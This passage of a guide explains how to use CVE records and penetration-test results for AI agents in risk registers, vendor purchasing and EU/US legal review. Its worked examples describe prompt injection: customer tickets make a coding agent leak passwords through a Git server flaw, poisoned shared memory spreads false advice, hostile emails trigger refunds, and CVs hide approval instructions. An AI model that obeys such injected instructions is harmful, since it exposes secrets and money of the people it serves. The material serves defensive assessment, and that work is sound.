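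It is a good reason to stop relying on quarterly reviews. The measures themselves also go out of date. A 30-day EPSS estimate that is six weeks old covers a period that has already ended. These intervals are a judgement based on that evidence:

- A script checks KEV, EPSS and CISA's SSVC values every day for each CVE in the deployment.
- If testers have demonstrated an attack, the owner restricts the agent the same day and reviews the finding within a week.
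- If a flaw is present but testers have not found a route to it, the owner reviews it within 30 days.
- If the flaw is unreachable as configured, the owner reviews it every 90 days and whenever the configuration changes.

The same-day restriction matters because it doesn't depend on a patch. The example company can remove the Git account's access to the deployment repository in minutes, then test the upgrade properly. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) also advises balancing the danger of a known flaw against the danger of installing a fix too quickly. (ERM is enterprise risk management, which covers all of an organisation's risks together.)

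### Why a list of CVEs is not a risk register

A risk register is an organisation's list of its risks, with an owner, likelihood, impact and treatment for each. NIST's guidance on registers for cybersecurity is the IR 8286 series, which it revised in 2025. A company that simply exported its scanner results for the two agents would have this instead:

| CVE | Product | CVSS 4.0 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
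| CVE-2025-68145 | mcp-server-git, coding agent | 6.4 | Upgrade |
| CVE-2025-68144 | mcp-server-git, coding agent | 6.3 | Upgrade |
| CVE-2025-68144 | mcp-server-git, release-notes agent | 6.3 | Upgrade |

Testers leaked data through the first flaw, found no route from a ticket to the second, and confirmed that the release-notes agent's program blocks the third, but the three rows look almost equally important. The memory failure is missing because it has no CVE. The list also has no place for the Git account's excessive access, so someone could close all three rows after the upgrade and leave the passwords exposed to the next flaw.

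NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) explains that a vulnerability causes harm only when a threat exploits it. Its example of a badly expressed risk is "I'm worried about floods", which nobody can analyse without knowing what might flood and what the organisation would lose. A risk-register entry that reads only "We have CVE-2025-68145" is inadequate for the same reason, since it doesn't identify what might be affected or what the organisation would lose.

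NIST addresses this by describing each risk as a cause-and-effect scenario with an asset, a threat, a vulnerability and a consequence. Scenarios and CVEs need not match one to one. The password leak, for instance, requires a CVE, an excessive permission and a prompt injection. One CVE could also contribute to several scenarios.

The FAIR Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* criticised the drafts for listing these elements without coherently defining a scenario, and urged NIST to express impact in money wherever possible. Using money helps a manager compare a leak with, for example, a late delivery, but a single figure can hide a lot of guesswork, so the estimates below include ranges.

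### Two model entries

These entries follow NIST's template for a detailed risk record, which supplements the short row in the register. The template has no separate fields for confidence or retest triggers, but an agent's entry needs both because the agent's behaviour varies and its parts change often. The dates, staff and costs are invented.

| Field | R-01: password leak, with a known CVE | R-02: false advice through memory, with no CVE |
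|---|---|---|
| Cause | mcp-server-git 2025.9.25 doesn't keep calls inside the permitted repository (CVE-2025-68145). Its account can read the deployment repository, and the agent reads customers' tickets | The agent saves unchecked claims from tickets in notes that every run shares |
| Event | A customer's ticket makes the agent post passwords in a comment | One customer's false claim about payment settings reaches another customer as the agent's advice |
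| Consequence | An intruder enters the production systems. The company has to investigate, replace passwords and may lose customers | The second customer's shop stops taking payments. The company pays for support and refunds and loses trust |
| Evidence and date | A direct call to the server and 6 of 20 tickets worked on the test copy, 23–25 November 2026. Vulnerability databases checked on 4 December | 0 of 60 trials worked with the first tickets and 9 of 30 with rewritten ones, on the test copy, 24–27 November 2026 |
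| Confidence | High that the attack works; low in how often customers will try it | High that the attack works; moderate in the success rate; low in how often customers will try it |
| Likelihood over 12 months, before treatment | About 4% (range 1% to 10%) | About 10% (range 2% to 30%) |
| Impact | $1 million (range $300,000 to $3 million) | $150,000 (range $20,000 to $500,000) |
| Exposure | About $42,000 | About $15,000 |
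| Owner | Head of platform engineering | Product manager for the coding agent |
| Treatment | Mitigate. Remove the account's access to the deployment repository on 4 December; search old comments for passwords; upgrade to 2025.12.18 or later by 11 December | Mitigate. Switch off shared notes on 4 December; by 18 December, store each customer's notes separately and have the program choose which to search |
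| Planned residual risk | Below 0.5%, or $5,000. A ticket may still steer the agent into revealing code from the shop repository | About 1%, or $1,500. A false claim may still spread through a cache or a note that staff copy |
| Retest trigger | The upgrade is complete; the model, prompt, tools or account changes; someone reports attacks on the server | The notes are separate; the model, prompt, memory search or cache changes; new people gain the right to write tickets |
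| Status and next review | Open; 11 December 2026 | Open; 18 December 2026 |

The 4% in R-01 comes from an event tree, a method that NIST recommends for following an attack through a chain of yes-or-no steps. The company guesses a 10% chance that a customer tries the attack within a year, and assumes that this customer would get five tickets assigned. If each ticket works 30% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. The company also assumes a 50% chance that the intruder uses the passwords before anyone notices. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 4.2%, and multiplying that by a $1 million loss gives an exposure of about $42,000.

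More testing would do little to improve this estimate. Six successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate of roughly 12% to 54%, which puts the chance of at least one success in five tickets between 47% and 98%. That range changes the exposure by a factor of about two. The company's guess about attackers matters far more, because a plausible range of 2% to 25% for that first step changes the exposure more than twelvefold. No penetration test can measure that step, but the company could look for suspicious tickets in its records and ask similar companies what they have seen. NIST also warns of availability bias, the tendency to focus on threats that come easily to mind, so the company shouldn't raise its guess sharply just because prompt injection has been in the news for a week.

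The likelihood for R-02 is rougher because the company estimated it directly, without estimating separate steps. A design decision causes the risk, so the owner is the person who can change that decision. A security team could monitor the repair, but it probably couldn't decide on its own how the product should remember customers.

Both entries use "mitigate", one of four responses in NIST's guidance. The company could instead accept a risk that falls within its agreed tolerance, transfer part of the cost to an insurer, or avoid the risk by removing the feature. Insurance could cover some of the cost of investigating a password leak, but it wouldn't restore customers' trust. If the company can't separate the notes by 18 December, leaving shared memory off would be a sensible way to avoid R-02, though answers would be less helpful.

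The residual figures are forecasts until the testers repeat the attacks. NIST provides separate fields for the planned result and the result after the controls are in place, which stops an owner from closing a risk just because the work is scheduled. For R-01, the testers should also confirm that the account can no longer open the deployment repository. The owners can then replace the forecasts and decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

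## Using CVE and test evidence when buying an agent product

The example company wrote its own coding agent, so its testers could read the code and tighten the permissions. A company that buys a finished agent usually has to judge it from public records and whatever the vendor agrees to share. Suppose the example company now wants to buy a support agent that will read customers' email, look up their invoices and issue refunds. A hostile email could cost it money on the first day, so it needs to know how much of the vendor's evidence applies to that use.

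### What public records reveal about a vendor

The CVE Program's public list of partners shows whether the vendor is a CNA. Under the program's rules, each CNA must publish its scope and link to its policies on assigning identifiers and disclosing flaws. Buyers should read the scope, because it may exclude particular products or not yet include one the vendor recently acquired. Participation is voluntary, so if the vendor isn't listed, buyers should look for a disclosure policy on the vendor's website.

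A buyer should also search for CVE records by product name, because any records from before the vendor became a CNA came from other assigners. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan) reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, with a scope that includes services as well as software.

Buyers of a hosted agent mainly need to know whether the vendor publishes flaws that customers can't patch. Microsoft committed in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to act. SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* describes a similar policy at Google. Both policies cover critical flaws, so less severe ones may still go unrecorded. OpenAI usually leaves flaws in its hosted services out of its CVE record, so that record is hard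 to compare with Microsoft's and Google's.

Microsoft was still publishing such records in May 2026, including one for an Azure DevOps flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10. Security Point Break (2026), a security news site, points out that customers in this position can only audit their logs, review their settings and trust the vendor's fix. A buyer should therefore find out ahead of time which logs it would get.

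To judge how complete the advisories are, the buyer can read the latest three and try to tell from each whether it would have been affected. This is much easier with Amazon's Kiro Web record than with Microsoft's EchoLeak record.

To work out how fast a vendor fixes flaws, a buyer needs to know when the vendor received the report and when the fix reached customers. CVE records often contain neither date. For EchoLeak, the public dates show only that the fix took less than about five months. Promises about response times can also mislead. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, but its policy sets no deadline for a fix.

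Repeated weaknesses are probably the most useful part of a vendor's history. CISA advises procurement managers to use the CWE Top 25 as a benchmark for evaluating vendors, but a vendor's own repeated weaknesses are more specific. A third missing permission check in the same set of connectors suggests that the developers are fixing each reported flaw without changing the design, whereas a single one may be an oversight. The buyer should compare the flaws' descriptions as well as their CWE numbers.

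A vendor whose CVE count jumped in the summer of 2026 may simply have had its code searched more thoroughly. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs in June was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. A fair comparison therefore uses similar products over the same months.

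Many flaws from these searches have no CVE record yet. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects. It knew of 629 patches and 230 CVE records. The total includes recent reports, so the low number of patches doesn't prove that maintainers are slow. An agent built on open-source packages could contain serious flaws that the maintainers know about and the buyer can't look up. An SBOM and VEX statements help mainly with flaws already public. The same is true of a pilot described in the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026), which explores letting suppliers explain how a flaw in someone else's component affects their own products.

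### Reading a penetration-test summary

Vendors often share a short summary instead of the full test report. Schellman says that most people, when asked about their goals for an AI penetration test, first answer that they need to satisfy a request for a report. A vendor with that goal has little reason to choose a demanding scope, so the buyer should read the scope before the findings.

Suppose the support agent's vendor sends a summary headed "No critical findings", with these details:

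| Item | In the summary | What it means for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 8–12 June 2026 | The results are six months old |
| Version | 4.2 | The company would receive 4.6 |
| Model | One that the vendor replaced in September | The injection results may not apply to the new model |
| Tools enabled | Help-centre search and invoice lookup | The email reader and refund tool were off |
| Attacker | A signed-in customer using the chat window | Nobody tried sending the agent a hostile email |
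| Exclusions | Outside services, including email and payments | The exclusions cover both ends of the planned use |
| Trials | 45 injection attempts, each made once | An attack that works occasionally could easily have failed |
| Open findings | Two High, "in progress" | The flaws may still be there |
| Testers | An outside firm; the vendor approved the summary | The vendor could have influenced the wording |

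The company's main worry is that a stranger's email will make the agent pay a refund. The testers couldn't send the agent email, and the agent couldn't pay refunds during the test, so the summary contains no evidence about that attack. Nothing in the test could move money, which also explains part of the headline, because testers rate a finding partly by the harm it could cause.

One of the High findings could be critical for this buyer. Suppose the testers found that the invoice tool doesn't check whether an invoice belongs to the customer who asks for it, which let one customer read another's invoice in the test. If the refund tool relies on the same missing check, a customer could collect a refund on somebody else's payment.

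The number of trials isn't reassuring either, since 45 independent attempts with a 2% success rate would all fail about 40% of the time.

Model changes are a common problem. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one of its models on 30 November 2026. A test summary can easily describe a model the product no longer uses, so the buyer should ask what the vendor retested after the switch.

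Vendors normally pay the testers, and that alone isn't a good reason to dismiss the results. It matters more whether the testers chose their own attacks, whether the vendor could remove findings, and whether the testing firm also built or sells the product's defences. The buyer can ask that firm to confirm directly that the summary matches its full report.

The company could ask the same testers to spend a few more days on version 4.6, with email switched on and the refund tool connected to a fake payment service. They already know the product, so this may cost less than hiring another firm. If the vendor refuses, the company could still buy the agent for invoice questions and leave the refund tool off, provided the vendor fixes the invoice flaw first.

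### Questions that lead to a decision

A long questionnaire is easy to send, but many of the answers won't affect the purchase. The company can keep its list short by asking only questions whose answers would change what it does:

| Question | Decision | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Which version, model, tools and attackers did the last test cover? | Whether to rely on it or pay for another | Scope and method sections of the full report |
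| Which findings are open, and what limits the harm meanwhile? | Whether to delay the launch or leave a tool off | List of findings with dates and retest results |
| May we attack our own copy before we sign? | Whether to commit now or start with a pilot | Written permission and testing policy |
| What can each tool's account do by default? | Which tools to enable first | Permission list and set-up guide |
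| How long did your last five serious fixes take? | Whether we need our own way to switch the agent off quickly | Advisories with report and repair dates |
| Will you tell us about flaws in the hosted service? | How closely to monitor it ourselves | CVE policy and past customer notices |
| Which tool calls can we see in the logs? | Whether we could investigate a suspected leak or false refund | A sample log from a test account |
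| How will we learn of a new model or tool, and can we try it first? | How much to budget for retesting | Past change notices and the model retirement schedule |

The first four answers should arrive before the company signs. The others can wait until the pilot if the company can leave cheaply.

A vendor may reasonably refuse to reveal how to exploit an open finding, but it can usually share the affected tool, the severity and the planned repair date without helping an attacker. If the vendor won't share these details, the buyer should assume that the finding affects a tool it plans to use.

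### Standard questionnaires and public-sector rules

The Cloud Security Alliance's CAIQ, a standard questionnaire for cloud providers, relies heavily on yes-or-no questions. One is whether the provider has a process for regular penetration testing by an independent third party. The support agent's vendor could truthfully answer yes, even though its tests did not cover email or refunds. A buyer can use the questionnaire to rule out vendors that do no testing, but still needs to see the scope of the tests.

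US federal rules are more demanding about the test itself. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, covers contracts from solicitations issued since autumn 2025. Agencies must test proposed systems as far as practicable. In independent evaluations, they must use test data they have defined, which should resemble real data and stay hidden from the vendor. If an agency lets the vendor do the testing, it must, where practicable, require results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, and the support agent's summary would not be nearly detailed enough.

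The memo mainly addresses whether a system performs well and safely enough for its purpose. Federal systems get security approval through a separate authorisation, which they need before deployment. OMB exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, so the memo may not cover some agents inside ordinary office software.

A later OMB memo on buying language models directs agencies to request the vendor's acceptable use policy and information such as model, system or data cards, according to ExecutiveGov. Agencies may also ask about evaluations and third-party modifications. These documents could help a tester understand the model, but a model card can't show which accounts the buyer's tools will use.

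In October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, introduced a clause that fits agents better. It covers agentic systems, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, writes that it also covers AI-enabled productivity tools. The government may run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factors it chooses. Zava adds that it may assess the system as deployed and configured for its users. Testing the system in that state would avoid the main defect in the support agent's test, in which the vendor had switched off the tools that mattered.

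Contractors that identify a material change that weakens a model's safeguards must also report it within seven days. Before replacing a model, they must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old and new models for at least 30 days for a major version or 15 days for a minor one. This obligation is weaker when another company controls the model's retirement. For agents, contractors must supply a summary of actions and retrieval sources, to the extent that the system records them.

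None of these provisions creates a general duty to disclose vulnerabilities. The seven-day deadline applies to changes, so a flaw present since launch wouldn't obviously trigger it. A separate set of GSA security requirements for contractors comes closer. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, contractors must get an independent assessment, document unfixed critical and high vulnerabilities, and submit quarterly scan reports. A scan would probably find an old Git server but miss an agent that pays refunds to the wrong customer.

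Public buyers in the EU get less help with testing. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document, not an official position. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also describes a light version for systems that are not high-risk, and a commentary. Article 8 of the high-risk version covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but leaves the substance to two annexes. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells writes that one annex is blank and the other nearly blank, and calls the article "an empty shell". A buyer who adopts the clauses still has to write the security requirements, including what testers should attack and which results would be unacceptable.

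Under the UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, developers should test the security of their systems before release and publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. The code is voluntary, so a buyer who wants either should ask for it in the tender.

### Twelve CVEs or none

Suppose the company rejects the vendor with the weak summary and is left with two invented competitors, Alder and Birch.

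Alder has published twelve CVEs for its support agent in 18 months and fixed all of them. According to its advisories, the median fix took 19 days, although one took 74. An outside firm tested the current version in October, with email and refunds enabled, and ran 60 trials of each main attack. Alder shares the full report, which has one open High finding.

Birch is younger and has no CVE records, disclosure policy or test report. Its agent reads email and drafts refunds, but the customer's staff have to make each payment in a separate system.

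In Alder's favor, the company can see how Alder responds when someone finds a flaw, and the test covers the planned use. But five of the twelve CVEs describe missing permission checks in connectors, including the one that took 74 days to fix. The median fix time doesn't show this. The company plans to use three of those connectors, so it has good reason to suspect a sixth flaw of the same kind.

Birch's lack of CVEs is almost worthless as evidence, so the case for it depends on its design. If the agent has no access to the payment system, a hostile email can't make it pay anyone. The email could still lead the agent to write a convincing draft that a busy employee approves. Staff would also spend 80 minutes a day on payments, assuming 40 refunds at two minutes each.

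The lack of a disclosure policy is a drawback because a researcher who finds a flaw has no obvious place to report it, and the company might first learn of it through an attack. But a small vendor can publish a policy and a contact address quickly, so the company should ask Birch to do so and see how it responds.

Testing both products with the same invented emails and a fake payment service would provide the most useful further evidence. At Alder, the testers should also call the refund tool directly through each of the three connectors, using one customer's account and another's invoice. Alder should show whether all connectors now share a single permission check, because a shared check would make a sixth flaw less likely. At Birch, the testers should confirm that the agent's account can't make payments, and the company should ask Birch for a private list of the past year's security fixes.

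If Alder's direct calls fail as they should and the email results are acceptable, Alder is the better choice. If a call pays out, Birch's manual payments look well worth 80 minutes a day, provided that Birch passes its own tests and publishes a way to report flaws. Before choosing Birch, the company should ask whether it can switch off Alder's refund tool. Doing so would give it much of the same protection against false payments from a vendor with a known repair record, although a missing permission check could still expose customers' invoices.

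## Using CVE and test evidence in legal review

Suppose the example company buys Alder's support agent in January 2027. In March it switches on a fourth connector without testing it, and a customer uses that connector to collect refunds on other people's payments. The October 2026 test report that Alder shared before the sale had one open High finding, a missing permission check in this connector. In April, Alder fixes the flaw and publishes a CVE record for it.

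The company's lawyers will read the same documents its buyers did. They need to work out what Alder knew and when, whether the product met a security duty, whether Alder had to report the flaw, and who bears the loss.

### What each document proves

| Legal question | CVE record | Test report | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the supplier know, and when? | A supplier that published the record knew by that date | The supplier knew once it received the report | Whether anyone told the supplier earlier |
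| Did the product meet a security duty? | The listed versions had a flaw | An attack worked on one version and set-up | What the law or contract required |
| Did the supplier have to report the flaw? | Very little, unless other evidence shows attacks | Very little, because the tester had permission | Whether a real attacker used the flaw, and whether a reporting law applies |
| Who bears the loss? | Nothing about this loss | The flaw could have caused such a loss | Whether it did, and how the contract divides the cost |

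The organisation that assigns a CVE identifier decides whether a vulnerability exists. It does not decide whether better work would have prevented the vulnerability, and a CVE record is not in itself a finding of negligence or of a legal defect. Negligence usually depends on whether the supplier took reasonable care, and even careful developers release software with flaws.

Alder's April record is therefore weak evidence of what Alder knew in March. The October report is much better evidence, but Alder's customer also had a copy. Alder could argue that the customer switched on a connector with a known flaw, and in many legal systems a court could reduce the compensation for that reason.

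The company also has to prove that the customer used this flaw rather than, say, an employee's stolen password. Neither document can show that, so the company should preserve the refund tool's logs as soon as it suspects a problem.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that a business supplies in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027.

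An agent that customers install is normally a product under the Act, but a hosted agent may not be. According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), which are not an official position, standalone software as a service is not a product. The Act does cover remote processing that a product needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer is responsible for the processing software. If Alder sold only a hosted agent, the Act would probably not cover it, but if Alder also supplied a desktop program that depended on the agent, the Act would probably cover both. Cloud providers of medium size or larger fall under a separate EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2.

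The example company's coding agent is probably outside the Act because the company built it for its own staff and doesn't supply it to anyone else.

Open-source components such as mcp-server-git are usually outside the Act unless their maker earns money from them. An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use may count as a "steward", which has lighter duties and faces no fines. But a manufacturer that builds an open-source component into its own product must take due care in choosing it, fix flaws in it and report them to the maintainers.

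From December 2027, manufacturers must supply products without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". "Known" and "exploitable" need different evidence. A public CVE record makes it hard to deny that a flaw was known. Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a compliance vendor's summary, adds that a flaw may also be known through a researcher's private report or the manufacturer's own testing. A manufacturer therefore would not keep a flaw unknown by delaying the CVE.

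Under the Act, a vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. SAFECode, a software industry group, suggests judging this by whether the vulnerability is reachable and whether other controls prevent its exploitation.

A vendor that sells an installed agent in 2028 with mcp-server-git 2025.9.25 still in it could hardly claim not to know about CVE-2025-68144. If the surrounding program blocked both vulnerable functions, as it does in the example company's release-notes agent, the vendor could argue that nobody can exploit the flaw in its product. A dated test of that block would be the vendor's best evidence. The argument would be weaker if customers could easily remove the block, because manufacturers have to consider reasonably foreseeable use.

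The Act's definition of a vulnerability doesn't mention CVE identifiers. A support agent that shipped with every customer's notes in one shared memory could therefore have an exploitable vulnerability even without one. The Act also requires a secure default configuration, with an exception for tailor-made products. The manufacturer would have a much better defence if a customer had turned off a working separation between users.

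### When a flaw has to be reported

The EU reporting duty applies to actively exploited vulnerabilities, which the Act defines as those for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used them in a system without the owner's permission. A successful penetration test therefore does not trigger the duty. The flaw that the customer used to collect false refunds meets the definition, so Alder would have to report it if the Act covered Alder's agent.

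ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) sets out the reporting deadlines. If the company gave Alder convincing evidence of the attack at 9 a.m. on Monday 8 March, Alder would have to send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A final report would be due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. The date of the CVE record would not affect any of these deadlines. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

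Manufacturers report through a single online platform, which was live by mid-September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that the reporting duty covers older products and continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. It also covers flaws in third-party components if attackers can exploit them in the manufacturer's product. A KEV listing for a component is therefore a reason to investigate at once, but doesn't prove that every product containing the component has a reportable flaw.

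Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the exploited flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it. Customers therefore get warnings that don't depend on CVE policy. This wouldn't have helped with a flaw like EchoLeak, however, because Microsoft knew of no attacks.

### Product liability

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation without proving negligence. The European Parliament's summary says that the directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification, including one made through an update, can bring them under the new ones. Each EU country applies the directive through its own law, so lawyers need to check the national version.

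The directive covers hosted agents more clearly than the Cyber Resilience Act does. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, it can be liable for the resulting defect.

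But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Financial loss and invasion of privacy do not create liability under it by themselves, so the most familiar agent failures, leaked files and false payments, mostly fall outside it. The example company couldn't use it to recover the refunds from Alder, but a family might have a claim if a hostile email made a home assistant delete their photographs.

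Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, safety-related cybersecurity requirements. A CVE record could help the family show that their assistant had a flaw, but they would still have to show that the flaw made the assistant legally defective and caused the deletion.

Test reports may matter more here than CVE records. If claimants present a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut that presumption. A manufacturer can't escape liability just because a criminal exploited the flaw, and it can be liable for failing to provide a security update within its control.

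### The AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article explicitly covers data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err, even though such failures may never receive a CVE.

These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that amendments extending the deadlines for high-risk systems took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in certain regulated products.

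A coding agent will usually not be high-risk, but a recruiting agent that shortlists applicants probably will be. Its owner could test it with CVs that contain hidden instructions to approve the candidate. The results would be far better evidence under Article 15 than a CVE search. One successful attack would not automatically prove a breach, because the article requires only an appropriate level of security. The owner would need to explain why the attacks' remaining success rate was acceptable and what a human recruiter checked afterwards.

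A high-risk AI system that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also covers counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires. An in-house recruiting agent that the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover couldn't use this route.

| Type of software | Cyber Resilience Act | Product liability | AI Act, Article 15 |
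|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that customers install | Yes | Yes, for the listed harms | Only if high-risk |
| Standalone hosted agent | Usually no | Yes, for the listed harms | Only if high-risk |
| Free open-source component | Usually only through the product that contains it | Usually only through the product that contains it | Usually only through a high-risk system that contains it |
| Agent built for the company's own use | Usually no | Possibly, if it harms a person in a listed way | Only if high-risk |

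### Enforcement in the United States

The US has no general federal equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead relies heavily on its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

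In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the FTC's power to act against unfair business practices extends to poor cybersecurity. The FTC had alleged that the hotel company stored card details in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and suffered three breaches. The ruling didn't depend on a particular CVE, so the same reasoning could apply to an agent with far too much access to customer data.

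In the FTC's 2019 case against Equifax, a credit-reporting company, a CVE identifier helped to show what the company knew and when. According to the complaint, Equifax received a government alert in March 2017 about CVE-2017-5638, a critical flaw in the Apache Struts web framework. Its security team ordered staff to install the patch within 48 hours, but nobody made sure that they did. Attackers used the flaw to reach data on about 147 million people. The case for poor security rested on what Equifax did during the following months and on other failings, such as weak separation between its databases. Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million in a settlement with the FTC, another federal agency and the states, so no court ruled on the allegations.

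In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to create a reasonable security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce. It would have been easier to write an enforceable requirement from a precise test finding.

A vendor's statements to customers create a separate legal risk. In 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle US government allegations that it had misrepresented the security of products it sold to federal agencies. The government argued that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had broken in. A vendor that advertises an agent as "protected against prompt injection" should therefore check that claim against its latest test report.

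### Contract terms

Alder's contract will probably determine who pays for the false refunds, since the company is unlikely to get compensation through EU product liability law or the FTC. Suppose the contract contains this common promise: "The supplier will fix any CVE with a CVSS score of 7.0 or higher within 30 days of publication."

The clause would not address the refunds in March, because Alder published the record in April, when it already had a fix. Alder probably controls the publication date too, so it could delay the deadline by delaying the record. The clause also discourages the openness that made Alder attractive, because it gives suppliers a reason not to publish.

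The score threshold is also a problem. GitHub and the NVD scored the file-overwriting flaw in mcp-server-git on opposite sides of 7.0, so the parties could disagree about whether the clause applies. The false advice that spread through the coding agent's memory has no score or identifier, so the clause would not cover a similar failure in Alder's agent.

A definition based on harmful results would work better:

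> A "security failure" is anything in the service, including its code, model, prompts, memory, tools and default settings, that allows (a) a person to see, change, delete or send data, or move money, without the right to do so; (b) content from an outsider to make the agent take an action the customer has not allowed; or (c) one customer's content to improperly change what the agent tells another customer or does for them. It counts even if it has no CVE identifier or happens only sometimes. It does not include a result that occurs only because the customer ignored a clear written warning about a setting.

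Suppliers will fairly object that nobody can promise a model will never follow a hostile instruction, so the contract shouldn't treat every security failure as a breach. It can require the supplier to give notice of every failure, limit the harm and work on a repair. Absolute promises should cover only actions that ordinary code can block, such as a refund on another customer's invoice.

The company might lose its claim under the exception for written warnings if Alder's October report counts as a clear warning about the fourth connector. The contract should require such warnings to appear beside the setting, where the person switching it on will see them.

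The remaining terms could look like this for the support agent. The time limits are suggestions, not legal standards.

| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Notice | Alder reports a confirmed security failure within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone has used it. The notice gives the affected dates, tools and models |
| Repair | Alder limits the harm within two days of confirming a serious failure and repairs it within 30. If it can't, the company may switch off the affected tool and pay less |
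| Permission to test | The company may attack its own test account with hostile emails and fake payments. Alder obtains consent from its own suppliers or lists what testers must avoid |
| Changes | Alder gives 30 days' notice of a new model, tool or wider permission, with a test version. Urgent security fixes may go in at once, with notice the same day |
| Reports | Alder shares the full scope, open findings and retest results after each test. It may remove working attack instructions |
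| Liability | A higher cap applies to unauthorised payments and data leaks than to ordinary faults |

If Alder charges $60,000 a year and caps its liability at one year's fees, a weekend of false refunds worth $150,000 would leave the company with at least $90,000 of the loss. A small supplier may be unable to pay more. In that case, the contract should require insurance, or the company should set a daily refund limit in its payment system. A daily limit of $5,000 would probably protect the company better than a higher cap that it had to enforce in court. A contract can't limit what an injured person may claim under the EU directive.

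Buyers of hosted agents can also copy duties from the Cyber Resilience Act into their contracts. The Act requires manufacturers to list their components, test products regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and publish information about the ones they fix. Alder could promise to do the same in 2027, whether or not the Act applies to it.

### For and against a detailed report

Some lawyers worry that a detailed test report creates a record of everything the client failed to fix. The example company's testers demonstrated the password leak by 25 November, but its risk register scheduled the removal of the Git account's access for 4 December. If a customer had stolen the passwords on 1 December, the two documents could have shown that the company left a serious danger in place for six days, though removing it would have taken minutes.

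Internal documents can also contradict public ones. In *SEC v. SolarWinds* (2024), a US judge dismissed most of the Securities and Exchange Commission's case over the software company's security disclosures. The judge let a claim about the security statement on the company's website proceed, partly because of alleged internal assessments that described much weaker practices. The agency dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

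The case for a detailed report is still stronger. Developers can't repair a flaw from a summary that leaves out how it works. A dated report, followed by a repair and a retest, is also among the best evidence that a company took reasonable care. Even without a report, the company may have learned of the flaw from emails, tickets or a researcher's warning, and a court may decide that it should have known anyway. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require the manufacturers it covers to test regularly and document the vulnerabilities they become aware of.

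Before the test, the company should agree who will receive urgent findings and who can switch off a tool the same day. Each finding then needs a dated decision, even if the decision is to accept the risk for a month, because a reasoned delay is much easier to defend than no response. Testers should describe what they did and what happened, and avoid legal conclusions such as "negligent" or "non-compliant", which they usually aren't qualified to reach.

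### Confidentiality and privilege

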